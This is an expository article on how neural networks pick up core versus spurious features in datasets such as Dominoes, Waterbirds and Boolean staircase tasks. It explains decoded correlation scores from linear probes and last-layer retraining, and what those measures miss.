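# Decoded core and spurious scores: measuring which features a trained network encodes, and what such measures miss

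## Core features, spurious features and the parts of a network

A neural network learns to sort images from labelled examples, and in those examples more than one pattern can go along with the label. Researchers often study this situation with a set of artificial images called Dominoes. Each image has a handwritten digit, a 0 or a 1, from the MNIST collection above a small colour photograph of a car or a truck from the CIFAR-10 collection. The correct label depends only on whether the photograph shows a car or a truck. But in the training images a 0 usually appears above a car and a 1 above a truck, so a network can label most of them correctly without using the photograph.

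Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made the original version of Dominoes, with 50,000 training images in which digit and photograph always agreed. Such data doesn't indicate that the photograph is the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept that setting and added two in which digit and photograph agree in 99% or 95% of the training images. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, also used the 99% and 95% settings. These images are useful because one can point to the features. The field has no general and rigorous definition of a "feature", as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, but in Dominoes a line across the middle of the image separates the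 two features.

### Features, groups and shifts

A core feature is the property of the input that determines the correct label, both in the training data and under any later change in the data being considered. In Dominoes, the core feature is whether the photograph shows a car or a truck. A spurious feature, such as the digit in Dominoes, correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to read the digit, the digit would be core and the photograph would be spurious.

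Natural data have the same problem, and Kirichenko and colleagues list some known cases. Most butterfly pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, also show flowers. Networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals.

The agreement rate, written λ, is the share of training examples in which the core and spurious features point to the same label. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) sets this rate by drawing each training example from one of two pools. The features agree in the first pool, which is chosen with probability λ, and conflict in the second. At λ = 0.5 the spurious feature carries no information about the label, and at λ = 1 it predicts the label perfectly. Values below 0.5 add no new cases, because one can swap the meanings of 0 and 1 in the spurious feature.

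If one writes each feature as +1 or −1, the product of the two is +1 when they agree and −1 when they conflict. The average product is therefore

λ · (+1) + (1 − λ) · (−1) = 2λ − 1,

which is the ordinary correlation coefficient as long as both values of each feature are equally common. So an agreement rate of 0.95 means a correlation of 0.9. Papers in this area tend to blur the two. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, give a balanced dataset a spurious correlation of 50%, which only makes sense as an agreement rate (the correlation coefficient there is zero).

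At λ = 0.95, a set of 10,000 Dominoes images, half of them cars, falls into four groups: 4,750 cars under a 0, 4,750 trucks under a 1, 250 cars under a 1 and 250 trucks under a 0. Digit and photograph agree in the two large groups, called the majority groups, and conflict in the two small ones, called the minority groups. A group-balanced version of this set would have 2,500 images in each group, making agreement and conflict equally common. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of a network's accuracies on the four groups.

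Two hypothetical networks show why that last number is useful. One uses only the digit, while the other uses the photograph and is correct 95% of the time in every group.

| Test images | Network that follows the digit | Network that follows the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training (λ = 0.95) | 95% | 95% |
| Group-balanced (λ = 0.5) | 50% | 95% |
| Association reversed (λ = 0.05) | 5% | 95% |
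| Worst group alone | 0% | 95% |

A distribution shift is a change between the training data and the test data. The shifts that matter most here are changes in λ, which varies down the rows of the table. Accuracy on any mix of the four groups is a weighted average of the accuracies on the individual groups, so it can't be lower than the worst group's accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the same reasoning to protect against every possible mix by training for the worst group. This guarantee holds only if the proportions of the groups change and the images within each group stay similar. If the training photographs were taken by day and the test photographs at night, worst-group accuracy on the daytime images would be very little guide to accuracy on the test images.

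### Four other datasets

Four more datasets come up throughout this literature, two of images and two of text.

- Waterbirds: the label is waterbird or landbird, and the spurious feature is a background of water or land, which matches the bird in 95% of the training images.
- CelebA: the label is whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and the spurious feature is gender, since under 1% of the training images show blond men.
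- MultiNLI: the label is whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", which often goes along with contradiction.
- CivilComments: the label is whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is a mention of a demographic group, by gender, race or religion for instance.

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Its smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A standard image network trained on it in the ordinary way classified every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in the training data, but only 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the same procedure gave 94.8% and 41.1%. A network can therefore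 fit every training image in the minority groups and have high average test accuracy, yet still often misclassify new images from one group.

### The embedding and the head

A network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer is the head. The list of numbers that it receives is the embedding, and all the earlier layers together serve to produce it. Write φ(x) for the embedding of an image x. With two classes, the head amounts to

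score(x) = w · φ(x) + b,

where w holds one weight for each number in the embedding and b is a constant. A positive score means truck, say, and a negative one car. The head is thus only a weighted sum. Any complicated processing of the pixels has to happen earlier, and whatever information about the image is missing from φ(x) is out of the head's reach.

This division makes it possible to replace the head without changing the rest of the network. One freezes the weights of the earlier layers, discards w and b, and fits new values on a chosen set of examples. Since the embedding of each image is now fixed, one can compute it once and store it. The remaining step is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for fitting a weighted sum to a yes-or-no outcome. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the whole network on the unbalanced data, then fitted new heads in this way on small group-balanced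 sets. With the embeddings of 1.2 million images already stored, they needed only minutes on a single graphics processor.

The new head can be trained on a different task from the old one, such as predicting the digit instead of the vehicle. The decoded scores are based on this idea.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find solutions that use simple features before complex ones, or instead of them. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has to tell white swans from bears. A rule based only on colour is simple and works except on polar bears, while a rule based on shape is more complex but could be almost perfect. They measure a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary between the classes needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A simple feature needs one piece, and one of their complex features needs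 four. On their datasets, the networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when every feature predicted the label perfectly. Qiu and colleagues instead count a feature as more complex if gradient-based training takes longer to learn it. By either definition, the digit in Dominoes is the easy feature, since a straight boundary separates the 0s from the 1s.

Simplicity bias can help or harm, depending on the simple feature. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes the more usual view that the bias is beneficial because, like Occam's razor, it steers training towards rules that carry over to new examples. Vasudeva and colleagues grant that it can help on test data that resemble the training data. It does harm when the simple feature is spurious and its association with the label then weakens or reverses.

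### From gradient to weight update

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. The gradient is, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimiser is a rule that uses the gradient to change the weights. Three optimisers are relevant to what follows.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient G on a small random batch of examples and updates the weights W by the rule W ← W − ηG, where η is the learning rate. A weight whose gradient is a hundred times as large as another's therefore moves a hundred times as far.

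Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The size of the gradient largely cancels out, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. On the first step, ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, every weight moves by exactly η, and its gradient determines only the direction.

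Muon updates a whole weight matrix W at a time. It combines recent gradients into a matrix G, splits G into directions that each have a strength (the singular value decomposition, G = USVᵀ), and sets all the non-zero strengths to 1, so the update is W ← W − ηUVᵀ. Computing the exact decomposition at every step would take too long, so Muon uses a fast approximation.

Muon is the newest of the three. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) mentions the language model DeepSeek-V4 among the systems trained with it. The paper also gives a reason to expect the choice of optimiser to affect which features a network picks up. In a simplified linear network, plain gradient descent learns the directions in the data one after another, strongest first, whereas a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed.

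They then trained an ordinary image network on handwritten digits with one extra lit pixel whose position gave away the label, and tested it on images where the digit and pixel conflicted. After training on the same images, the SGD network's predictions matched the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network's matched the pixel more often. SGD is not the safer choice in general, because Muon overtook it on images without the pixel when the researchers made the training pixel brighter. That fits the linear picture, because a bright enough pixel becomes the strongest feature and SGD then learns it first.

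### Equal accuracy, different features

Even outside toy examples, two networks can reach the same test accuracy and still have learned different things. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that minimises the loss on the worst group. In one setting the average accuracies were nearly identical, at 97.3% and 97.4%, but the worst-group accuracies were 60.0% and 76.9%. Vasudeva and colleagues trained the same language network on MultiNLI with SGD and with Adam. The average accuracies were 80.2% and 81.8%, and the worst-group accuracies were 54.4% and 67.2%.

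Anyone who has group labels for the test data can find such differences from a network's predictions alone. But those predictions, and therefore worst-group accuracy, depend on the head as well as the embedding. Suppose two networks both classify every truck under a 0 as a car. One network's embedding may still separate cars from trucks, but its head gives the distinction too little weight. The other network's embedding may not contain the distinction at all. Because their outputs on those images are the same, one has to examine the embeddings to tell the networks apart.

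## How the decoded scores are computed

To examine an embedding, researchers fit a new head to it and count the new head's mistakes. The details are easiest to follow when both features are short formulas, as in a dataset that Qiu and colleagues built from strings of +1s and −1s. Researchers can make either feature in this dataset harder by changing a single number, whereas in Dominoes they can't easily adjust how hard it is to tell a car from a truck. They can also generate as many examples as they like.

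### The Boolean features dataset

An input x is a list of n numbers, each of them +1 or −1. The positions in the list fall into three blocks:

- c core coordinates, written x_c
- s spurious coordinates, written x_s
- u irrelevant coordinates, written x_u, which are random and have nothing to do with the label

So n = c + s + u. The core function f_c maps the core coordinates x_c to +1 or −1, which gives the label y = f_c(x_c). A second function, f_s, maps the spurious coordinates to +1 or −1, which gives the spurious feature. The two functions share no coordinates, just as the digit and the photograph in Dominoes occupy different halves of the image.

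Suppose first that every coordinate is an independent, fair coin flip. This is the uniform distribution, D_unif. Keeping only the strings with f_c(x_c) = f_s(x_s) gives the agreeing distribution, D_same, and keeping only the others gives the conflicting distribution, D_diff. Within each, all the remaining strings are equally likely. These are the two pools behind the agreement rate λ, and the training data are their mixture:

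D_λ = λ · D_same + (1 − λ) · D_diff.

Qiu and colleagues also require both functions to be unbiased, meaning that each equals +1 on exactly half of all possible inputs. The two features then agree on half of all random strings, so D_unif is an equal mixture of D_same and D_diff. Group-balanced data are therefore nothing more than random strings, which cost nothing to make. One can also rewrite the training mixture as

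D_λ = 2(1 − λ) · D_unif + (2λ − 1) · D_same.

At λ = 0.9, training on D_λ is the same as taking 20% of the examples from random strings and 80% from strings in which the features agree. The second weight is the correlation coefficient, 2λ − 1. If any product of spurious coordinates has correlation r with f_s on random strings, its correlation with the label in training is (2λ − 1)r. The corresponding correlations for the core coordinates don't depend on λ. The spurious coordinates on their own still look like coin flips, so a network can learn the spurious feature only through its relation to the label.

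### Parity and staircase functions

The paper chooses f_c and f_s from two families of functions. The parity function of degree d is the product of d coordinates, x₁x₂…x_d. It equals +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Flipping any one coordinate flips the result, so knowing all but one of the coordinates gives no information about the result.

The staircase function of degree d is a sum of products, each one coordinate longer than the last:

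x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x_d.

The threshold staircase function, sc_d, keeps only the sign of this sum. It is +1 if the sum is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. Take d = 3 and x = (+1, −1, +1). The three terms are +1, −1 and −1, the sum is −1, and so sc₃(x) = −1. The full list has only eight rows:

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁ | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂x₃ (parity) | Sum | sc₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | +1 |
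| +, +, − | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| +, −, + | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +, −, − | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| −, +, + | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| −, +, − | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −, −, + | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| −, −, − | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The function amounts to a majority vote among its three terms. It is +1 on four rows and −1 on four, so it is unbiased, as it is for every odd d. (With an even d the vote can tie, and because ties count as +1 the labels come out uneven.)

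The table also shows why staircases are much easier to learn than parities of the same degree. The first coordinate alone matches sc₃ on six of the eight rows, a correlation of 0.5. A network can start from x₁, then add x₁x₂, and so on, and the resulting steps in its training curve give the functions their name. Parity has no such starting point, since x₁ matches the parity column on only four of the eight rows. Learning time grows exponentially with d for parities but only polynomially for staircases. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases the better model of real data, where learning also tends to proceed from simple patterns to more complicated ones.

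In their main experiments, they set λ = 0.9 and pair a spurious parity of degree 4 with a core parity of degree 10, and a spurious staircase of degree 7 with a core staircase of degree 14. Vasudeva and colleagues used the same λ, with strings of 50 coordinates, a core staircase of degree 8 and a spurious staircase of degree 1, so the spurious feature was the value of one coordinate. The other 41 coordinates were irrelevant.

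### Correlations of the network's own output

Let h(x) be the score that the network gives to input x, so that its sign, sgn(h(x)), is the network's prediction. Two numbers describe how closely the predictions follow each feature:

C = E[f_c(x) · sgn(h(x))]  and  S = E[f_s(x) · sgn(h(x))].

E is the average over group-balanced data, here D_unif. C is the output core correlation and S is the output spurious correlation. As with the product of the two features, each average is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. For C, this equals 2 × accuracy − 1. A value of 1 means the network's output always matches the feature, and 0 means it matches no more often than chance.

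The scores must be computed on balanced data, where a network that computes only f_s has C = 0 and S = 1. On training data with λ = 0.9, the same network would have a core correlation of 0.8.

C and S together determine how the network does on each kind of example. Write a for its accuracy where the features agree and b for its accuracy where they conflict. Then

C = a + b − 1 and S = a − b, so that b = (1 + C − S) / 2.

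A network with C = 0.6 and S = 0.3, for example, is right on 95% of the agreeing examples and 65% of the conflicting ones. Qiu and colleagues remark that the core correlation closely matches worst-group accuracy. The two are equal if the network gets every agreeing example right, because then a = 1 and b = C, assuming the two groups within each pair are equally hard. A network that follows neither feature also has C = 0, but its accuracy is 50% in both kinds of group.

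The sizes of C and S also cannot add up to more than 1, because a single prediction can match only one of the features when they conflict.

### From linear probes to competing features

The decoded scores use the predictions of a newly fitted classifier instead of the network's own. The technique goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached a small classifier, called a probe, to each layer of a fully or partly trained network. Each probe takes the layer's activations, forms one weighted sum per class and turns the sums into probabilities. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers because they measure the network without influencing it. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so the fit can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

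A probe measures how well a weighted sum can use the information in a layer, not how much information the layer holds. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so it can't add information about the image. But deeper layers can put the information into a form that a weighted sum can use more easily. In a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, the error of the probes on ImageNet fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of computer code for the same picture. The code holds more information, but a person couldn't read it in time to escape the lion.

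Their probes predicted the classes on which the network had trained, though they noted that other labels would work too. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used such labels to study competing features. They made images that each had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained networks to classify the images by one property, froze the networks and fitted a linear decoder for each property. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour was much easier to decode than shape from the trained network.

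The same paper uses a forerunner of the Boolean dataset. Each input consisted of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 carried an easy feature that a single weighted sum can compute, and the other 16 carried a hard one that requires an exclusive-or, the two-input case of parity. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature did, from 50% to 100%. They decoded both features from the last hidden layer. To test separately whether the network used a feature, they evaluated it on data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. Qiu and colleagues cite both papers for their decoded correlations. Their own dataset differs in that the core feature always determines the label and the difficulty of each feature is adjustable.

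### Fitting and scoring the decoder

Write φ(x) for the embedding, as before. A decoder for the core feature is a new weighted sum, g_c(x) = w_c · φ(x) + b_c, whose weights come from a fit to f_c. A decoder for the spurious feature, g_s(x), has the same form and its own weights, from a fit to f_s. The decoded core correlation and decoded spurious correlation are

DCC = E[f_c(x) · sgn(g_c(x))]  and  DSC = E[f_s(x) · sgn(g_s(x))],

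again averaged over group-balanced data. Qiu and colleagues estimate them in three steps, which they repeat at the end of every epoch (on the Boolean data, every 10,000 training examples). Let m be the size of a group-balanced validation set.

1. Take 2,000 examples from the validation set, or half of it (m/2, rounded up) if that is fewer. Run them through the frozen network and store the embeddings.
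2. Fit a logistic regression to the stored embeddings, with the core feature as the target for DCC or the spurious feature for DSC. Use the default settings of scikit-learn, a common Python library.
3. Take another sample of the same size, compute its embeddings, and average the product of the decoder's prediction and the true feature.

Balance matters in the second step as well as the third. If the two features mostly agreed in the sample used for fitting, a decoder meant for the core feature could do well by reading out the spurious one. This doesn't work on balanced data, where the spurious feature does not predict the core feature. The fresh examples in the third step keep a decoder from scoring well by fitting chance patterns in its own sample. Scikit-learn's default penalty on the sum of the squared weights (an ℓ2 penalty) also helps a little against such overfitting. Qiu and colleagues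 report that tuning the type or strength of the penalty improved the scores only marginally.

Now suppose that a decoder for the core feature is right on 1,510 of 2,000 scoring examples. Its accuracy is 0.755, and

DCC = (1,510 − 490) / 2,000 = 0.51.

A decoder for the spurious feature that is right on 1,780 examples has an accuracy of 0.89, and

DSC = (1,780 − 220) / 2,000 = 0.78.

The counts are made up, but 0.51 and 0.78 are the average scores that Vasudeva and colleagues report for networks trained with SGD on their Boolean data. A score of 0.51 means that the decoder is right about three times out of four, not about half the time, as an accuracy of 0.51 would mean. The two scores add up to 1.29, which would be impossible for C and S because both come from the same predictions. DCC and DSC come from two separate decoders, so both can reach 1 if the embedding makes both features easy to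 decode.

With 2,000 scoring examples, scores like these have a standard error of about 0.01 to 0.02. Smaller validation sets give less precise scores. The smallest groups in the usual Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced subset has 532 images, with 266 for the fit and 266 for scoring. A correlation of 0.51 then has a standard error of about 0.05.

Some datasets have more than two classes or more than two values of the spurious feature, and there a product of ±1s no longer makes sense. Qiu and colleagues then use the share of matches minus the share of mismatches:

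corr(f, h) = P[f(x) = h(x)] − P[f(x) ≠ h(x)].

The score is still 2 × accuracy − 1, but random guessing no longer scores 0. With three equally common classes, as in a balanced version of MultiNLI, random guesses are right a third of the time and score −1/3. A score of 0 there means 50% accuracy, which is well above chance.

### Decoded worst-group accuracy

Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of decoder to compute a different score, the decoded worst-group accuracy. They refit the head to predict the label on group-balanced data, then reported the network's worst-group accuracy on the test set.

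They fitted a new head so that they could leave the test images unchanged. They had first tested whether a network trained on Dominoes had learned to tell cars from trucks by blacking out the digit and testing the network on the photograph alone. That test was open to doubt because a handwritten 1 typically has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that relies only on the top half of the image may treat a blank top half as a 1.

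For Dominoes they set aside 20% of the training data, with the four groups equally represented, to fit the new head. For Waterbirds, CelebA and the two text datasets they used a more elaborate recipe, which is also the basis of their method for making networks more robust, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It differs from the three-step procedure in most of its details:

| | Decoded correlations | Decoded worst-group accuracy |
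|---|---|---|
| Target of the fit | Core feature for DCC, spurious feature for DSC | Core feature |
| Data for the fit | One balanced sample of up to 2,000 examples | Ten random balanced subsets, each containing the whole of the smallest group |
| Penalty on the weights | ℓ2, at the default strength | ℓ1, at the strength that gives the best worst-group accuracy in validation |
| Final score | Average over all groups, from −1 to 1 | Lowest accuracy of any group, from 0 to 1 |

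Most of these choices respond to a shortage of balanced data. The CelebA validation set has nearly 20,000 images but only 182 of blond men, so a balanced subset has 4 × 182 = 728 images. That is far fewer than the number of weights to fit, since a ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers. The ℓ1 penalty, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets many weights to exactly zero, so most of the embedding has no effect on the new head's output. Before the fit, the researchers also rescale each number in the embedding to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise the penalty would fall hardest on numbers that vary little, because they need large weights to have any effect.

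To choose the strength of the penalty, they try seven values, fitting heads on half of the validation data and comparing them on the other half. They then use the best value to fit ten heads on subsets of the full validation set. Each subset keeps all 182 blond men and draws a new random 182 from each of the other groups, so the ten fits together use more of the data. Averaging the weights of the ten fits still gives a single head, because an average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

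Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the same recipe in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, but mainly to compare the embeddings that different training methods and network designs produce. With the same settings, they also fit a head to predict the spurious feature, such as the background in Waterbirds instead of the bird, and reported its accuracy on the worst group. This score relates to decoded worst-group accuracy roughly as DSC relates to DCC.

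The method needs examples from every group, but one of the datasets, a collection of chest X-rays, didn't have them. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature was a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition. As far as Izmailov and colleagues could tell, the data contained no healthy patients with a drain, so they couldn't balance the groups and instead fitted the new head to all of the validation data. The score on that dataset therefore doesn't measure how well the disease can be decoded with the drain's influence removed, and they say they weren't trying to measure that there.

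For the core feature, DCC and decoded worst-group accuracy can come from the same decoder, but worst-group accuracy also depends on how the decoder's mistakes are distributed across groups. The earlier decoder, which is right on 1,510 of 2,000 examples, with 500 examples in each group, has a DCC of 0.51 however its mistakes are distributed. If they are spread evenly, its accuracy is about 75% in every group. If it is right on all 1,000 agreeing examples and on 255 in each of the conflicting groups, its worst-group accuracy is 51%. In the most uneven case, it is right on every example in three groups and on only 10 in the fourth, so its worst-group accuracy is 2%.

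## Encoding a feature and relying on it

A decoded score describes the embedding, but a network's predictions also depend on its head. The output correlations C and S describe those predictions, and together they determine the network's accuracy at any agreement rate.

### What C and S say about accuracy

Recall that C and S together give the accuracy a on examples where the features agree and the accuracy b on examples where they conflict:

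a = (1 + C + S) / 2  and  b = (1 + C − S) / 2.

Now suppose the features agree in a share λ′ of the test examples, which may differ from the training rate λ. The network's accuracy is then λ′a + (1 − λ′)b, or

accuracy at λ′ = (1 + C + (2λ′ − 1)S) / 2.

The earlier example network, with C = 0.6 and S = 0.3, has an accuracy of 92% at λ′ = 0.9, 80% at 0.5 and 68% at 0.1. Accuracy is linear in λ′ with slope S, so it changes by S as the features go from never agreeing to always agreeing. On balanced data, S has no effect and accuracy is (1 + C)/2. Qiu and colleagues call the core correlation "exactly the mean group accuracy", but the two are equal only after this rescaling.

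Accuracy is linear in the agreement rate, so a network's accuracies at two rates determine C and S. For example, accuracies of 92% at λ′ = 0.9 and 80% at λ′ = 0.5 give C = 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.6 and S = 2 × (0.92 − 0.80) / 0.8 = 0.3, from which we can predict the accuracy at every other rate. As with the guarantee from worst-group accuracy, the prediction holds only if the images within each group stay similar.

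DCC and DSC can add up to more than 1, unlike |C| and |S|, and they do in real networks. Qiu and colleagues refitted the heads of image networks to each feature in turn and got 0.80 for the core feature and 1.00 for the spurious one on Dominoes, and 0.83 for both on Waterbirds.

### Two networks with the same embedding

Suppose two networks share an embedding of two numbers, φ(x) = (f_c(x), f_s(x)). Network A's head gives these numbers the weights (1, 0), and network B's head gives them the weights (0, 1).

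| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| DCC | 1 | 1 |
| DSC | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy at λ′ = 0.9 | 100% | 90% |
| Minority accuracy | 100% | 0% |

The decoding procedure discards the original head, so we cannot use decoded scores to distinguish A from B, even with more data or a better decoder. Likewise, if two optimisers produce networks with equal decoded scores, the networks' minority accuracy could still differ by any amount.

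Less extreme heads can behave the same way. A head might give positive weight to both features, α to the core feature and β to the spurious one. It then predicts correctly when the features agree and follows the more heavily weighted feature when they conflict. Its predictions therefore match those of A if α > β and those of B if α < β. When α and β are nearly equal, a tiny change in the head can move minority accuracy from 0% to 100%. The change is more gradual in a real network because the strength of each feature varies from image to image.

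### What follows from a low score

Decoded scores support one inference about predictions, an upper limit on the original head's core correlation, C. Let DCC* be the highest core correlation that any weighted sum of the embedding can reach on balanced data. The original head is one such weighted sum, so DCC* ≥ C.

The original head is also a candidate decoder for the spurious feature, even though training fitted it to the label. So the best possible decoded spurious correlation, DSC*, is at least S. Flipping the sign of every weight turns a correlation of −0.4 into 0.4, so the full result is

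|C| ≤ DCC*  and  |S| ≤ DSC*.

A low decoded score therefore limits how much the network can rely on the feature. If DSC* is 0.1, the network's accuracies on agreeing and conflicting examples differ by at most 10 percentage points. If DCC* is 0.2, its accuracy on balanced data is at most 60%, so it gets 60% or less on at least one of the two kinds of example. A high decoded score shows only that some head could use the feature. The network's actual head may not use it, as in networks A and B.

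In practice, the fitted decoder may be less accurate than the best possible one. Logistic regression minimises a smooth loss rather than the number of mistakes, and the penalty shrinks its weights. With 2,000 examples and an embedding of 2,048 numbers, it will also fit some chance patterns. So a fitted DCC of 0.5 doesn't quite prove that C is at most 0.5.

The work of Izmailov and colleagues contains a small example of this. They trained a network on Waterbirds with group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the loss on the worst group. The network's original head had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, and a refitted head got 90%. The best possible head can't be worse than the original, so the refit did not find it. A simple safeguard is to compute C and S on the same balanced examples as the decoded scores. If |C| is higher than the fitted DCC, the original head is the better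 decoder.

### Refitting the heads of real networks

Kirichenko and colleagues found real pairs of heads that behave much like A and B. They made three versions of Dominoes, in which the bottom half of each image shows a car or a truck, a 7 or a 9, or a coat or a dress. They trained a fairly small image network, ResNet-20, from random weights on each version.

When the two halves agreed in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three versions. A new head on the same embedding could still tell 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy, but not cars from trucks. When the halves agreed in 99% or 95% of the training images, the new heads did well on all three versions and almost matched networks trained and scored on images without the top digit.

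A high decoded score does not prove that the network learned the core feature during training, because what a network learns for one task can be useful for another. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the 0s and 1s alone, then fitted new heads for the bottom halves. These heads scored 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. The original networks trained with perfect agreement did about as well as the control on clothes and vehicles, so those scores are weak evidence that they learned the core feature. They did better on 7s and 9s, scoring 99%. Networks trained with 99% or 95% agreement beat the control on all three versions, which is stronger evidence that they learned the core feature during training.

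They also used ColorMNIST, where each image shows a coloured digit. The label is one of five pairs of digits (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on), and the spurious feature is one of five colours. Each pair has its own colour, which appears in a set fraction of that pair's training images.

| Share of training images in the pair's own colour | Worst-group accuracy, original head | Worst-group accuracy, refitted head |
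|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

When colour was not associated with digit, the same kind of network reached 94.5% accuracy with its original head. Between the first and third rows, accuracy falls by 44 points with the original head but by only 2 with the refitted head. So over that range, the stronger association mainly changes how the head weighs the features. The last two rows also show some loss of digit information in the embedding. There is reason for some caution about the 77.3%, because a new head can classify digits to some extent even from the embeddings of untrained image networks.

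For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues also tried removing the spurious feature from the test images while keeping the original head. They put the birds on a plain grey background:

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background agree in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Agree in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Agree in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
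| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background. It still classified birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network trained on grey images. Its original head must therefore have given the bird some weight, but too little to override a conflicting background.

The head's scores fit this account. The score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which is roughly how the heads with weights α and β work. The researchers also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. When bird and background agreed perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on full images and 92.7% on backgrounds alone. So a preference for backgrounds doesn't fully explain the failure on Waterbirds.

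### How much the head explains on natural data

Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the heads on group-balanced validation data for each of the four standard benchmarks. Worst-group accuracy rose on all four, but average accuracy (weighted by the group sizes in training) fell somewhat.

| | Worst group, original head | Worst group, refitted head | Average, original head | Average, refitted head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
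| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The drop in average accuracy is expected because the new head gives less weight to the spurious feature, which helps predict the label as long as the test data have the same mix as the training data.

The refitted heads must have been using a core feature already in the embedding rather than learning it from the balanced data, because the balanced sets were too small to teach a network that feature. When the researchers trained all the layers from scratch on the same data, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA.

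It is less clear where the embedding got the core feature. The image networks were pretrained on ImageNet before being trained on Waterbirds or CelebA. A new head fitted to the ImageNet embedding, without training the embedding on Waterbirds, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds. When the network instead started from random weights and was trained on Waterbirds, its original head reached 6.9% and a refitted head 53.9%. The high scores on Waterbirds therefore mostly show that training on a biased dataset doesn't destroy features the network already has.

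CelebA is far larger than Waterbirds and gives better evidence of learning. The ImageNet embedding alone gave 73.1% on CelebA, while a network trained from random weights got 39.8% with its original head and 85.0% with a refitted one.

Izmailov and colleagues tested whether methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious features also produce better embeddings. They compared ordinary training with group DRO and with methods that give rare groups or rare classes more weight. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they refitted both heads, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. Across six datasets, including satellite photographs and chest X-rays, none of these methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after a refit. This suggests that the methods had mainly improved the head rather than the embedding.

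Other changes to training also affected reliance and encoding differently:

- **Stopping early.** With several of the special methods, worst-group accuracy fell late in training, so one had to stop early to get a good result. Refitting the head recovered the accuracy even from the late networks.
- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights during training. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy with their original heads, about 5 points below the best setting. After a refit they had the highest.
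- **Network design.** The researchers trained 78 networks on Waterbirds, with various designs and kinds of pretraining. Many had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% with their original heads, whatever their average accuracy. After a refit, worst-group accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with average accuracy.

The weight-decay result is a problem for using decoded scores to pick a robust network, because the setting with the best embedding was the worst choice for anyone keeping the original head.

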